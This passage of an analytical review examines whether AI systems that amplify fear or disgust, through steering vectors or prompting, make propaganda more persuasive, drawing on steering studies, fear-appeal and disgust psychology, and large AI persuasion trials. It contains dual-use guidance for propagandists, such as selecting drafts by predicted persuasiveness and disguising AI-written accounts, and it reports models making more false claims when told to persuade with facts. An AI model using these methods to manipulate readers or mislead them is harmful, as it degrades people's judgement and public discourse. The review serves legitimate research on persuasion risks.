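Those smaller figures are also flawed, because they average over all six kinds of steering. Turning up joy lowers disgust, which partly cancels the effect of turning up disgust. Across all six, the average disgust rating rose only from 0.7 to about 1.7. None of the three columns isolates λ's effect on disgust in texts steered towards disgust, so the plain ratings are a better guide.

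The ratings also support the claim that disgust and fear respond most strongly. Disgust and fear each rose by about four points, while no other emotion rose by more than about two and a half. The effect sizes do not support the claim, because joy's headline effect size, 0.618, is slightly larger than disgust's.

### Readers saw several emotions at once

Texts steered towards disgust also seemed angry to readers. At a steering strength of 0.20, readers rated them 3.21 for disgust, 2.32 for anger, 1.80 for sadness and 1.61 for fear. Texts steered towards fear scored 2.53 for fear and 1.91 for sadness. Texts steered towards anger scored 2.34 for anger and about 1.6 each for sadness and disgust.

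At 0.15, the setting that Diallo and colleagues recommend, readers saw slightly more sadness (2.17) than disgust (1.98) in the texts steered towards disgust. The largest change at that setting was in joy, which fell by about one and a half points. Mild steering towards disgust may therefore add as much gloom to a text as disgust. If such a text did change someone's mind, it would be hard to know which emotion was responsible.

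Some of the overlap probably comes from changes in content. In one published example, the model describes a typical day for a family in the 1980s. Without steering, the parents make bacon and toast, and the family plays board games after dinner. When the model is steered towards anger, the children wear hand-me-downs and their mother does the laundry by hand because she can't afford a washing machine. A reader who finds this sad may be responding to the poverty that the model added.

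The automatic classifier missed most of the overlap. As the steering strength rose, its scores for the other emotions mostly stayed level or fell, partly because it divides a fixed total of probability among the emotions, so a higher score for disgust leaves less for the rest. Diallo and colleagues report correlations between the classifier's scores and people's ratings of 0.985 for disgust and 0.973 for fear, but each correlation is based on only eight pairs of averages, and any two measures that rise steadily will correlate highly.

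### Perceiving an emotion is different from feeling it

Diallo and colleagues asked participants which emotions they would assign to the text, not which emotions they felt, so a fear rating of 4.80 doesn't show that anyone was afraid.

Readers often feel a different emotion from the one they perceive in a text. *GoodNewsEveryone* (Bostan, Kim and Klinger, 2019) asked annotators which emotion dominated a news headline and, separately, which emotions they felt while reading it. One headline reported that a couple had infuriated officials by landing a helicopter in a nature reserve. Two annotators saw anger in it and one saw disgust, but one felt annoyed, one felt unpleasantly surprised and one felt nothing. By contrast, in *EmoBank* (2022), a large collection of texts with emotion ratings, ratings from the reader's perspective were more emotional than ratings from the writer's.

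Readers are also not especially good at identifying the emotion a human writer meant to express. In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) collected social media posts that combined text with an image, and asked the people who wrote them what emotion they had expressed. Three readers then tried to identify it. They scored 0.47 overall, 0.44 for fear and 0.38 for disgust on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when readers miss an emotion the writer reported or choose one the writer didn't.

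*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found lower scores with a longer list of 28 categories. Readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, other readers scored 0.28, and language models scored 0.40.

For propaganda, agreement among readers matters more than the writer's intention, because a steered model may feel nothing and its operator mainly needs readers to see the same emotion. Bagdon and colleagues found that readers agreed with one another somewhat more than with the author, with reader agreement scores of 0.52 for fear and 0.44 for disgust. Many readers of a post written to express disgust will still see something else in it.

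### Whether emotional wording hides bad reasoning

Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, tested whether emotional wording makes faulty arguments harder to recognise. They took short arguments from teaching materials, each containing one of five fallacies, such as arguing that everyone should like coffee because 95% of teachers do. They then prompted language models, without using steering vectors, to rewrite the arguments to evoke one of six emotions. They tried four methods: adding a personal story, adding a mental picture, using more vivid language, and swapping in emotionally loaded words.

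In a first test with eight models, Chen and colleagues report that the rewriting raised emotional appeal in 94% of cases and preserved the faulty reasoning in 89%. The 94% seems to count averages rather than individual arguments, because in the appendix 30 of the 32 combinations of model and method (94%) scored higher on average than the originals. The share of individual rewrites that became more emotional could be lower.

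The models were much worse at producing a particular emotion. Chen and colleagues report that the intended emotion differed from human judgments in 74% of cases, although the averages in their appendix imply about 64%. Random guessing among the seven answers would be wrong about 86% of the time, so the models had some control. The human judges also agreed only weakly with one another, which would produce mismatches even if the models had followed their instructions perfectly. Still, a propagandist who asks for fear may often get text that readers associate with a different emotion.

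For the main experiment, the researchers kept the four models and three methods that worked best, mainly because these left the reasoning intact. They dropped vivid language because it often changed the argument. This gave them 800 rewritten arguments to compare with 200 originals. For each argument, three readers identified the fallacy it contained, if any, chose the emotion they felt most strongly, and rated how convincing it was from 1 to 5.

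Readers recognised fewer of the faulty arguments once rewritten, labelling about 86% of the rewrites as fallacious compared with about 91% of the originals. They were also worse at naming the type of fallacy in the rewrites. F1 fell from 0.563 to an average of about 0.48, a relative drop of 14.5%.

The emotional wording did not make poor arguments seem good. Readers found the rewrites only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing than the originals, even though ratings had much more room to rise than to fall. Readers gave 59% of arguments the lowest possible rating, and the average was 1.67 out of 5.

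Missed fallacies could account for nearly all of this small increase. Readers found arguments they judged free of fallacies about one standard deviation more convincing than the rest. If they judge five more arguments in every hundred to be free of fallacies, the average convincingness rating should rise by about 0.05 standard deviations, close to the 0.04 that Chen and colleagues found. This calculation is rough, and cause and effect could be reversed, because people may be less likely to look for a fallacy in an argument they already find convincing.

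An argument isn't always more persuasive when readers miss its fallacy. Loaded words lowered the F1 score to 0.473 and made the arguments slightly less convincing than the originals. Added stories lowered it about as much, to 0.468, but made the arguments a little more convincing. Readers may recognise loaded words as an attempt to influence them even when they miss the fallacy.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from emotion. Chen and colleagues didn't have the models rewrite the arguments in a neutral tone, so the comparison mixes emotion with every other change the rewriting made. Length is an unlikely explanation, since readers did better on rewrites with more added words. But the originals are textbook examples of fallacies, and almost any rewording might make them harder to recognise. The experiment also included no sound arguments, so we can't tell whether readers of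 emotional text reasoned worse or just became more reluctant to call something a fallacy.

### Fear and disgust had different associations

Chen and colleagues' readers often felt nothing. They reported an emotion for only 51.6% of the arguments, and fear was the rarest.

When readers did report fear, they were worse at identifying fallacies, with an F1 of 0.283 compared with 0.437 when they felt no emotion. They also found those arguments roughly 0.3 standard deviations more convincing. Readers who felt disgust identified fallacies about as well as those who felt no emotion, with an F1 of 0.461, and found the arguments slightly less convincing.

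This would suggest that fear is the more useful emotion for a propagandist with a weak argument, but the evidence is thin. The researchers could randomise the wording but not what readers felt. Someone taken in by an alarming argument is more likely to be afraid of what it describes, which would produce the same pattern even if fear had no effect on reasoning. The researchers made 21 comparisons between emotions. About one should be statistically significant by chance at the usual threshold, and eight were, so the differences are probably not all due to chance. But the difference between fear and no emotion would not be significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

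*Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (Chen and Eger, 2025), an earlier paper by two members of the same team, also found that emotion had limited effects. They had GPT-4o raise or lower the emotion in English and German arguments while keeping their meaning. Readers then compared pairs of arguments and chose the more convincing one. Changing the emotion left their choice unchanged in roughly 54% to 62% of cases.

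When more emotion changed readers' choices, whether it helped or hurt an argument depended on the material. In parliamentary debates, it helped more often than it hurt, by an average of eight percentage points. In a set of German arguments on subjects such as health, law and finance, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%. Chen and Eger suggest that readers wanted factual evidence on those subjects. The researchers did not separate fear and disgust from other emotions, so the result for debates could come from anger or pride.

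### Comparing the two main studies

| | Steering study | Fallacy study |
|---|---|---|
| How the model added emotion | Steering vectors at up to eight strengths | Prompts, with no scale of intensity |
| Texts | Stories, descriptions and opinions | Short, faulty arguments |
| Baseline | The same model's unsteered answer | The human-written original |
| Readers per text | 10 | 3 |
| Question about emotion | What the text conveys | What the reader feels |
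| Other measures | Clarity | Fallacy recognition and convincingness |

Diallo and colleagues have better evidence of cause than Chen and colleagues. The same model wrote both versions, and the ratings rose with the strength of the steering, so steering almost certainly caused the change. But they did not measure whether the change affected readers. Chen and colleagues measured two effects on readers, but their baseline differed in more than emotion.

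The results can't be combined directly. Nobody knows how the rewritten arguments would score on the 0-to-7 scale, so it is unclear whether they match a steering strength of 0.10 or 0.30. Stronger emotion might hide more fallacies from readers, or it might make them suspicious.

Neither study shows that amplified text makes people feel more fear or disgust. Diallo and colleagues did not ask readers what they felt, and Chen and colleagues report what readers felt across all 1,000 arguments without comparing the rewrites with the originals. Neither study measured whether readers changed their opinions, and a reader can find an argument for banning mobile phones a little more convincing but still oppose a ban.

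Both studies also paid people to read to the end, so neither could measure how many would have stopped at a revolting first line.

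## Psychology experiments: what fear and disgust do to opinion

Psychologists have tested frightening messages since the early 1950s. On average the messages change opinions a little, but it is much less clear that a very frightening message works better than a moderately frightening one. The best-known disgust experiments have held up badly, although they tested a kind of disgust that propagandists would rarely depend on. This research shows how much emotional messages change opinions and behaviour, which is the fourth of the five links, but it can't show what a model adds because people wrote the messages.

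### Threat and the ability to act

A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat in order to change what people think or do. The best-known account of why some fear appeals fail is the extended parallel process model, which Witte published in 1992. In this model, readers first judge how severe the threat would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If it seems serious, they then judge their efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out.

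*Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains that when threat and efficacy both seem high, people try to control the danger, for example by looking for information or deciding to get vaccinated. When the threat seems high but efficacy seems low, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing down the threat or rejecting the message.

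Suppose a notice warns parents that the water in the town pool could make children ill. If it also says that a shower after swimming removes the risk, a worried parent can act on the warning. Without that advice, the same parent may find it easier to decide that the council always exaggerates.

*How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* describes an older, upside-down-U theory, in which persuasion rises with fear up to a point and then falls because people turn away from a message that frightens them too much. In Witte's model, strong fear can keep working as long as efficacy keeps up with it. Both theories give reasons to doubt that turning up fear alone reliably persuades people. A fear setting doesn't add a remedy to the message, and it might even remove one, since "a shower is enough" is probably the least frightening sentence in the notice.

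### The average effect of a fear appeal

The largest test of these ideas is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many earlier ones. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues combined 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants. In each sample, one group saw a more frightening message than the other, and the researchers then measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Tannenbaum and colleagues expressed the difference between the groups as Cohen's *d*:

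$$d = \frac{\text{mean of the frightened group} - \text{mean of the comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another, so *d* can be compared across studies that used different scales. The pooled effect was 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35. If opinions follow a bell curve and half of the comparison group supports a proposal, an effect of 0.29 means about 61% of the frightened group would support it.

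Some kinds of message did better than others:

| Feature | Effect (*d*) | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Includes a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 92 |
| No statement about efficacy | 0.21 | 154 |
| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 | 166 |
| Stresses both severity and personal risk | 0.39 | 78 |
| Stresses personal risk only | 0.43 | 20 |
| Stresses severity only | 0.23 | 125 |
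| Stresses neither | 0.12 | 17 |

Messages with an efficacy statement had twice the effect of messages without one, which fits Witte's model. But the messages without one still worked, so the stronger claim that fear backfires without a remedy looks wrong as a general rule. Audiences with more women also responded slightly more strongly.

These comparisons are between different studies, so messages with efficacy statements may also have been better in other ways. Experiments that varied efficacy directly suggest that it helps, but not every time. In Wong and Cappella's experiment, the threat had no effect on people's intentions when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large effect when it was high (0.81). In an experiment by Ordoñana and colleagues, the threat worked about equally well without an efficacy message (0.59) and with one (0.52).

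Stressing severity alone did worse than stressing personal risk alone, but this result is less certain because the interval for personal risk runs from 0.08 to 0.79. If it is right, it matters for amplified text, because the easiest way to make a sentence more frightening is to make the harm sound worse, and that does nothing to convince readers that the harm will happen to them.

Researchers still disagree about whether to use fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. According to Tannenbaum and colleagues, earlier meta-analyses also disagreed: Witte and Allen (2000) found positive effects on some outcomes, de Hoog and colleagues (2007) found no positive effects on some, and Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) found some negative effects.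 Tannenbaum and colleagues had far more studies than the earlier meta-analyses and no sign that unsuccessful studies were missing, so their average effect of 0.29 is the best available estimate. But results varied between samples much more than chance would explain, so the average poorly predicts the effect of any particular message.

It is also uncertain how much of the effect came from fear. Researchers measured how frightened people felt in only 71 of the 248 samples. In those, the groups given the frightening messages reported one standard deviation more fear than the comparison groups, so the messages did frighten people. But a frightening message can also make readers angry, guilty or disgusted, and it usually contains information that the comparison message lacks.

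### Whether more fear keeps working

Comparing a frightening message with a mild one doesn't show whether an even more frightening one would do better. Earlier meta-analyses had tried to answer this by pooling studies with only two levels of fear, but one team's "moderate" can be another's "low". Tannenbaum and colleagues therefore used only studies with at least three levels and compared the high level with the moderate one.

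Tannenbaum and colleagues found no difference between moderate and high fear. The pooled effect was −0.05, very slightly in favour of moderate fear, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24. They suggest that fear has a maximum effective level, beyond which adding more neither helps nor hurts.

That is a reasonable guess, but the interval is too wide to establish it. An effect of 0.24 would be nearly as large as the average benefit of a fear appeal, and an effect of −0.34 would more than cancel that benefit. The test had only 21 samples, and their results differed sharply. High fear did better in nine, worse in ten and the same in two. In one sample of 59 previously vaccinated people, it did worse by 2.58 standard deviations. The unweighted average of all 21 results is −0.06, or +0.06 without that sample.

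The high-fear messages may also have frightened people no more than the moderate ones did. If so, the experiments provide little evidence about what happens when readers are more afraid. But the practical result is the same for someone turning up fear in a text, because a stronger description is wasted effort if it doesn't frighten readers more.

### Emotional appeals compared with factual ones

A propagandist could use facts instead of emotion. *The Influence of Affective and Cognitive Appeals on Persuasion Outcomes* (Ng, See and Cheung, 2025) compared the two across 133 samples from 22 countries, with 29,338 participants. Affective appeals work on feelings, for example with emotional words or smiling faces, while cognitive appeals give facts or describe benefits.

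Ng and colleagues found that emotional appeals had a small average advantage over factual ones, 0.105 standard deviations. The advantage varied so much that the true effect in a similar new study could be anywhere from −0.66 to 0.87. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread they estimated, emotional appeals would do worse than factual ones in about 39% of settings.

Some of this variation was between countries. In collectivist societies, which place more weight on belonging to a group, affective appeals had an advantage of 0.193. In individualist societies, such as the United States and Britain, the difference was close to zero (−0.033). Ng and colleagues suggest that people in collectivist societies treat other people's emotions as more relevant to their own. The two kinds of society also differ in many other ways, so the cause could be something else.

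The meta-analysis covers emotional appeals in general, including cheerful ones, and leaves out stories and attacks, which are common in propaganda. It therefore can't show whether fear persuades better than facts. It is still evidence against the common assumption that emotion is nearly always more persuasive than information.

### Fear in politics

Most fear-appeal research is about health. Tannenbaum and colleagues found only 13 samples about the environment or society, with an average effect of 0.24 and an interval from 0.02 to 0.45. Fear appeals seem persuasive on these topics too, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

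The effect of a frightening message may depend on who is threatened. In a 1965 experiment by Powell, a frightening message changed men's attitudes by 0.84 when the threat was to their families and by 0.01 when it was to the nation. When the threat was to the men themselves, the message did worse than its comparison, at −0.52. Each figure comes from fewer than 30 people, so the results only hint that threats to the nation may persuade people less than threats to their families.

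Fear may also work better on unfamiliar subjects. Smart and Fejer tested frightening messages about drugs in 1974. Messages about marijuana barely changed people's intentions, with effects of −0.05 among people who didn't use it and −0.17 among those who did. A message about a drug that did not exist had an effect of 1.66. People had presumably heard plenty about marijuana already, but knew nothing that could contradict a claim about an imaginary drug. If politics works the same way, fear would be most useful for inventing a threat and least useful in an old argument where everyone has already taken sides.

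Frightened people also look for information. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, reports that fear appeals generally improved information seeking, attitudes and intentions. The information seeking could help or harm a propagandist, because a frightened reader may find either more propaganda or a correction. Only one of the reviewed studies measured what people did. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus, with or without a fear appeal, and detected no difference in vaccination rates between the two groups.

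The link between fear and support for protective policies is harder to establish. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* cites research in which people with more fearful personalities were readier to accept pandemic restrictions. This is a correlation across people, so it can't show that frightening someone would make them support a restriction. Fear might still have that effect, because fear appeals worked better for one-time actions, and supporting a policy can take as little as voting or signing a petition once, with the government doing the rest. However, the one-time actions studied were mostly things like vaccinations.

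### Disgust from something irrelevant

Psychologists distinguish incidental disgust, which comes from something unrelated to what a person is judging, from integral disgust, which comes from the thing itself. Someone judging a library feels incidental disgust if they read about it in a room that smells of rubbish, and integral disgust if the library's books are covered in mould.

Researchers studied incidental disgust because it seemed to isolate the emotion. A bad smell contains no argument, so if it makes people judge a thief more harshly, the feeling must be responsible. In an influential 2011 experiment, Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, fruit punch or water, and asked them to rate how wrong six acts were, such as taking library books without checking them out. People who had the bitter drink judged the acts 1.09 standard deviations more harshly than those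 who had water, a very large effect.

Eleven research groups later repeated the experiment with 1,137 people. In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues report that the pooled effects were smaller than the original ones and that all the confidence intervals included zero. In one further analysis, the bitter drink produced harsher judgements than water, but not than fruit punch. If disgust were the cause, the bitter drink should have produced harsher judgements than both. Ghelfi and colleagues conclude that the theory has little to no support.

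The wider literature has the same problem. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 studies, 19 of them unpublished. The overall effect size of incidental disgust on moral judgment was 0.11, with 0.17 in the published studies and 0.03 in the unpublished ones. This is what one would expect if researchers published the studies that found an effect and didn't publish the ones that failed to.

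Landy and Goodwin then estimated what the published literature would show without that bias. Results from small studies vary widely, but they should fall evenly on both sides of the true effect. Too many of the small published studies found large positive effects. A standard correction added ten hypothetical studies to balance them, and the estimated effect dropped to −0.01. This correction is rough, since nobody knows how many studies are missing, but the unpublished studies support the same conclusion without it.

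The size of the effect also depended on how disgust was caused. Tastes and smells had the largest effects, and pictures had smaller ones. When people only read about, imagined or remembered something disgusting, the effect was practically zero. This last result is the most relevant to written propaganda, because text can only describe disgusting things.

Landy and Goodwin found that disgust made people judge harmless acts somewhat more harshly, with an effect size of 0.21 across 13 studies. But *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* later reported two experiments, with 87 and 510 people, in which disgust did not change ratings of neutral or wrong acts. Disgust does not seem to make people behave worse either. *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?* (2020) repeated three earlier experiments with 1,239 people in total and found no effect.

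### Disgust at the subject itself

Given the replication failures, putting a revolting picture or paragraph next to an unrelated political claim probably won't make readers judge the claim's target more harshly. But a propagandist would usually make the target itself seem disgusting, and those experiments did not test that.

Integral disgust is hard to study because the information that causes it can also change opinions directly. If a leaflet says that a café's cook never washes his hands, readers may feel disgusted and think worse of him. But they could think worse of him without feeling disgust, because unwashed hands are a good reason to avoid his food. Landy and Goodwin point out that even some experiments meant to study incidental disgust had this problem, because they caused disgust by showing people behaving badly. Participants may have disapproved of those people and carried that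 disapproval over to the next question.

There is better evidence that people who are easily disgusted tend to judge others more severely. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, pooled 512 results from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23, so differences in disgust sensitivity account for about 5% of the variation in moral judgement. Landy and Goodwin also cite a study in which easily disgusted people held more conservative views on abortion and gay marriage.

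None of this shows that making someone disgusted changes their politics. The cause could run the other way, because strict people may be quicker to notice body odour or dog mess on the pavement. The link also doesn't seem specific to disgust. In *Re-evaluating Moral Disgust*, Landy and Piazza found that sensitivity to many kinds of feeling is associated with extreme judgements of many kinds, moral or not, so some people may just react strongly to everything.

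Some psychologists suspect that disgust has more to do with disease than morality, and that it mainly affects judgements of people and groups who seem to carry infection. That would fit dehumanising propaganda that compares people to vermin. It would also mean that experiments about shoplifting and library books tested the wrong kind of judgement. Even if this theory is right, a reader must first accept that the target is contaminating, and a stronger adjective may not persuade them.

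Tannenbaum and colleagues note that fear appeals can also disgust people, and that disgust might explain some or all of their effect. A vivid description of a diseased lung, for example, both frightens and disgusts. Graphic images may not be necessary, since messages with pictures or video had an average effect of 0.20, compared with 0.36 for text. However, the intervals around these averages overlap, and the text and images were about different subjects.

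### Climate claims in five countries

A large experiment from November 2026 tested the kind of wording that people associate with propaganda. Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen (2026), in *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, showed true and false statements about climate change to 5,121 people in Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Poland. Some statements were plain, and others used one of seven persuasion techniques:

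- appealing to authority;
- presenting only two options;
- sowing doubt;
- calling opponents names;
- using a stock phrase to shut down discussion;
- saying that everyone agrees;
- using emotionally loaded language.

Overall, the techniques slightly lowered agreement, mainly because people agreed less with true claims. The average effect on false claims was not statistically significant. A campaigner with accurate facts would therefore have done better, on average, to state them plainly.

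*Some persuasion techniques make misinformation more persuasive but backfire for true information*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that two of the seven techniques helped false claims. One was an assurance that renowned scientists were confident of the claim, and the other was an insistence that there were only two options and no middle ground. Neither depends much on emotion. Name-calling, which described experts as biased and paid lobbyists, lowered agreement with both true and false claims, as did the stock phrases. Loaded language, the technique closest to a fear or disgust setting, was not among those that helped false claims more than true ones.

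Participants' initial views may explain part of the pattern. Most accepted climate science, and 92% said climate change was happening. Agreement with true claims was already high, so it had more room to fall than to rise. Agreement with false claims started low, which makes it more striking that the techniques did not raise it on average.

Bruns and colleagues expected people with extreme views on climate change to be harder to influence, but found that the techniques influenced them more. A propagandist might therefore get a stronger reaction from committed readers than from undecided ones, though not always the intended one.

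The researchers used standard phrases for each technique, which made the comparison clean but the writing clumsy. A skilled writer or a good model would work the technique into the argument, where readers might not notice it. The experiment gives reason for caution about crude amplification, but it is weaker evidence about subtle amplification.

### Backfire, reactance and distrust

An intense message can fail in several ways. It backfires if readers end up further from the sender's position than they would have been without it. One possible cause is reactance, in which people who feel that a message threatens their freedom to decide become angry and argue back. Readers may also lose trust in the source, which can weaken its later messages even if this one did no damage.

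On average, fear appeals seem to backfire rarely. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, advice or audience for which they reliably did worse than the comparison. But they did backfire in individual experiments. In the early 1950s, Janis and Feshbach tested frightening messages on people with different levels of anxiety. The messages had an effect of −0.14 among less anxious people and −0.68 among more anxious ones. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the reactions Janis and Feshbach described: people stopped paying attention, turned against the communicator, or avoided the threat by forgetting it or playing it down. If other anxious audiences respond the same way, a message that frightens the average reader could put off readers who were already anxious.

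Reactance depends more on commands than on threats. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a meta-analysis of 33 studies, compared language that threatened people's freedom to choose, such as "You must stop using the pool today," with language that did not, such as "you may want to avoid the pool today." Language that threatened freedom was associated with more anger (a correlation of 0.21) and more negative thoughts (0.17). People who felt more anger were less persuaded (−0.23).

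Multiplying the two correlations for anger gives a rough estimate of the cost:

$$0.21 \times (-0.23) \approx -0.05$$

A correlation of −0.05 corresponds to a *d* of about −0.10. Reading this as the effect of anger assumes that anger caused people to reject the message, but some may have been angry because they already disagreed with it.

Describing losses instead of gains made almost no difference to reactance (−0.02), although only a few studies tested this. A writer can therefore probably describe a danger without making readers feel pushed around. But as the text becomes more alarmed, it may also become bossier. For example, "the filter is failing" may turn into an order such as "you cannot let your children near that pool".

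Trust in the source matters too, but the evidence comes from scattered experiments. In 1975, Fukada tested fear appeals from high- and low-credibility sources. When the message gave readers little sense of efficacy, the effect was 0.58 for the high-credibility source and −0.19 for the low-credibility one. With a greater sense of efficacy, the effects were 0.89 and 0.31. De Hoog and colleagues found a slight difference in the opposite direction in 2008, so the pattern isn't universal. If it usually holds, alarming language is more likely to backfire for an anonymous account than for a health service.

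Fukada also tested warnings, in an experiment on women published in 1983. The fear appeal had an effect of 0.99 with no warning, 0.58 when the women were warned that the message was meant to persuade them, and 1.08 when they were warned only that it would be frightening. The groups were small, but the result makes sense, because people expect a message about danger to be frightening and become suspicious when they think somebody wants something from them. An amplified message is therefore most likely to lose trust when the exaggeration makes the writer's purpose obvious.

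### A message more intense than a competent person would write

Competent propagandists already write frightening text, so the relevant test of amplification compares high fear with moderate fear. The 0.29 for fear appeals in general mostly measures an effect that propagandists could already achieve without amplification.

Suppose that half of the people who read a well-written, moderately frightening message support a proposal. The table shows how many would support it after a more intense version, under different assumptions:

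| Assumption | Effect of the extra fear (*d*) | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion keeps rising with felt fear | +0.06 | 52% |
| Best estimate for high against moderate fear | −0.05 | 48% |
| Top of that estimate's confidence interval | +0.24 | 59% |
| Bottom of the interval | −0.34 | 37% |

The first row uses the samples in which researchers measured felt fear. In these samples, one standard deviation more fear went with 0.30 standard deviations more persuasion. If the intense version raised felt fear by another 0.2 standard deviations, persuasion would rise by 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06 standard deviations. This is a high estimate because it assumes that fear caused all the added persuasion and that its effect never levels off. Even so, if the text also became more commanding, the estimated loss of 0.10 through anger would exceed the gain.

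The most likely result is a change of a couple of percentage points in either direction. Few studies compared high fear with moderate fear, so a large gain or a large loss can't be ruled out. A two-point gain would still matter to someone with millions of readers, but they could not count on a gain without testing the message first.

Changes of this size are normal for political messages. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* tested ten strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by one to four percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes. Plain information can do more when the aim is to correct a specific belief. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), telling people that scientists agree humans are causing climate change reduced misperceptions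 of that agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, but only slightly changed their beliefs about climate change itself.

Turning up the fear helps more when a draft is flat, because the experiments support going from little fear to moderate fear. A writer can also add one calm sentence telling readers what they can do about the threat. Fear appeals that included this information had twice the effect of those that didn't.

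## Randomised trials of persuasion written by AI

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to different messages by chance, so a consistent difference between the groups afterwards should come from the messages. Recent trials leave little doubt that AI-written arguments can change opinions and even get people to sign petitions. Instructing a model to use many facts changed opinions more than asking it for stories or moral appeals. None of these trials isolated the effect of fear or disgust, although one recorded how often a model used manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear.

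### Conversations and short messages

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments that are by far the largest of these trials. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and several universities. They tested 19 models on 707 political positions and collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in the UK, some of whom took part more than once.

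Participants rated their agreement with three statements about an issue from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statements again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasion effect is the difference between the groups' final ratings, adjusted for their initial ratings. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by 9.4 points.

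Reading a 200-word message written by a model moved participants' opinions by 6.1 points in one experiment and 6.9 in another. Conversations with the same models moved opinions by about three points more, but the result for messages is more relevant here because propagandists mostly publish posts.

In the experiment with a follow-up, that advantage had disappeared a month later. Opinion was still 3.2 points higher after a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 3.0 points higher after its written message. Both figures are uncertain by a point or more, but they give a propagandist little reason to expect a long chat to have more lasting influence than a short post.

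### Facts did more than stories or moral appeals

The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions. The basic instruction, which only told the model to be as persuasive as possible, moved opinion by 8.3 points. The table shows how many points each of the other seven raised or lowered that figure. The last column gives the average number of fact-checkable claims per conversation.

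| Instruction | Change from basic instruction, all experiments | Change, third experiment | Claims, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give many facts and much evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Choose freely among all the strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Show that other people agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
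| Appeal to the person's moral values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Draw out the person's views first | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

Storytelling, the closest of these to emotional writing, made no difference on average. The estimate rules out an average gain of more than about half a point. Moral reframing, which ties a proposal to values the listener already holds, did slightly worse than the basic instruction.

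Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the pattern to information. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. But the number of claims can't fully explain the pattern. In the third experiment, models told to show that others agreed persuaded people less than models given the basic instruction, even though they made 12 claims per conversation rather than 4.3. Claims about what other people think may be less persuasive than claims about the issue.

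Amplifying emotion may leave less room for facts. If turning up the fear displaced five claims from a conversation, the loss would be about 5 × 0.30 = 1.5 points, and the fear would have to add that much to break even. This calculation assumes that the claims caused the persuasion, which the comparison between strategies supports but does not prove.

The table also can't show whether facts persuade better than fear, because the researchers counted claims without separating frightening ones from reassuring ones. A statistic about drownings, for example, is factual but can also frighten people. Alarming facts could therefore explain some of the success of the fact-heavy conversations.

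The weak results for stories may also depend on who seems to be telling them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may find a personal or empathetic approach less convincing from an AI. Their consent form told participants that they might be talking to one. A propagandist running fake accounts would hide the use of AI, so stories might work better for the propagandist than they did in this study.

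### Choosing drafts that persuade

An operator can generate several drafts and keep the one most likely to persuade, rather than the most frightening. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the predictor chose among them.

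This added 2.3 points to the persuasion effect of the open-weight models, about as much as the instruction to use facts did. It made an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, which had moved opinion by about 6 points, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Researchers steering models towards fear and disgust have most often used models of that size. The gain for closed models was only 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts differed less from one another.

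Choosing drafts by predicted persuasion has a measured benefit, unlike choosing them by fear, but it requires collecting tens of thousands of conversations, which is a serious obstacle for a small group. Fine-tuning models on persuasive conversations had no clear benefit (+0.3 points), and tailoring arguments to the individual added 0.4 points. Training a model with ten times as much computing power would add an estimated 1.6 points.

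### More facts, and more false ones

A second model with web search checked the chatbots' claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of claims as accurate overall. The instruction to use facts lowered that share in every model tested in the third experiment:

| Model | Accurate claims with other instructions | Accurate claims when told to use facts |
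|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 90% | 84% |
| GPT-4.5 | 82% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 78% | 62% |
| Grok 3 | 73% | 45% |

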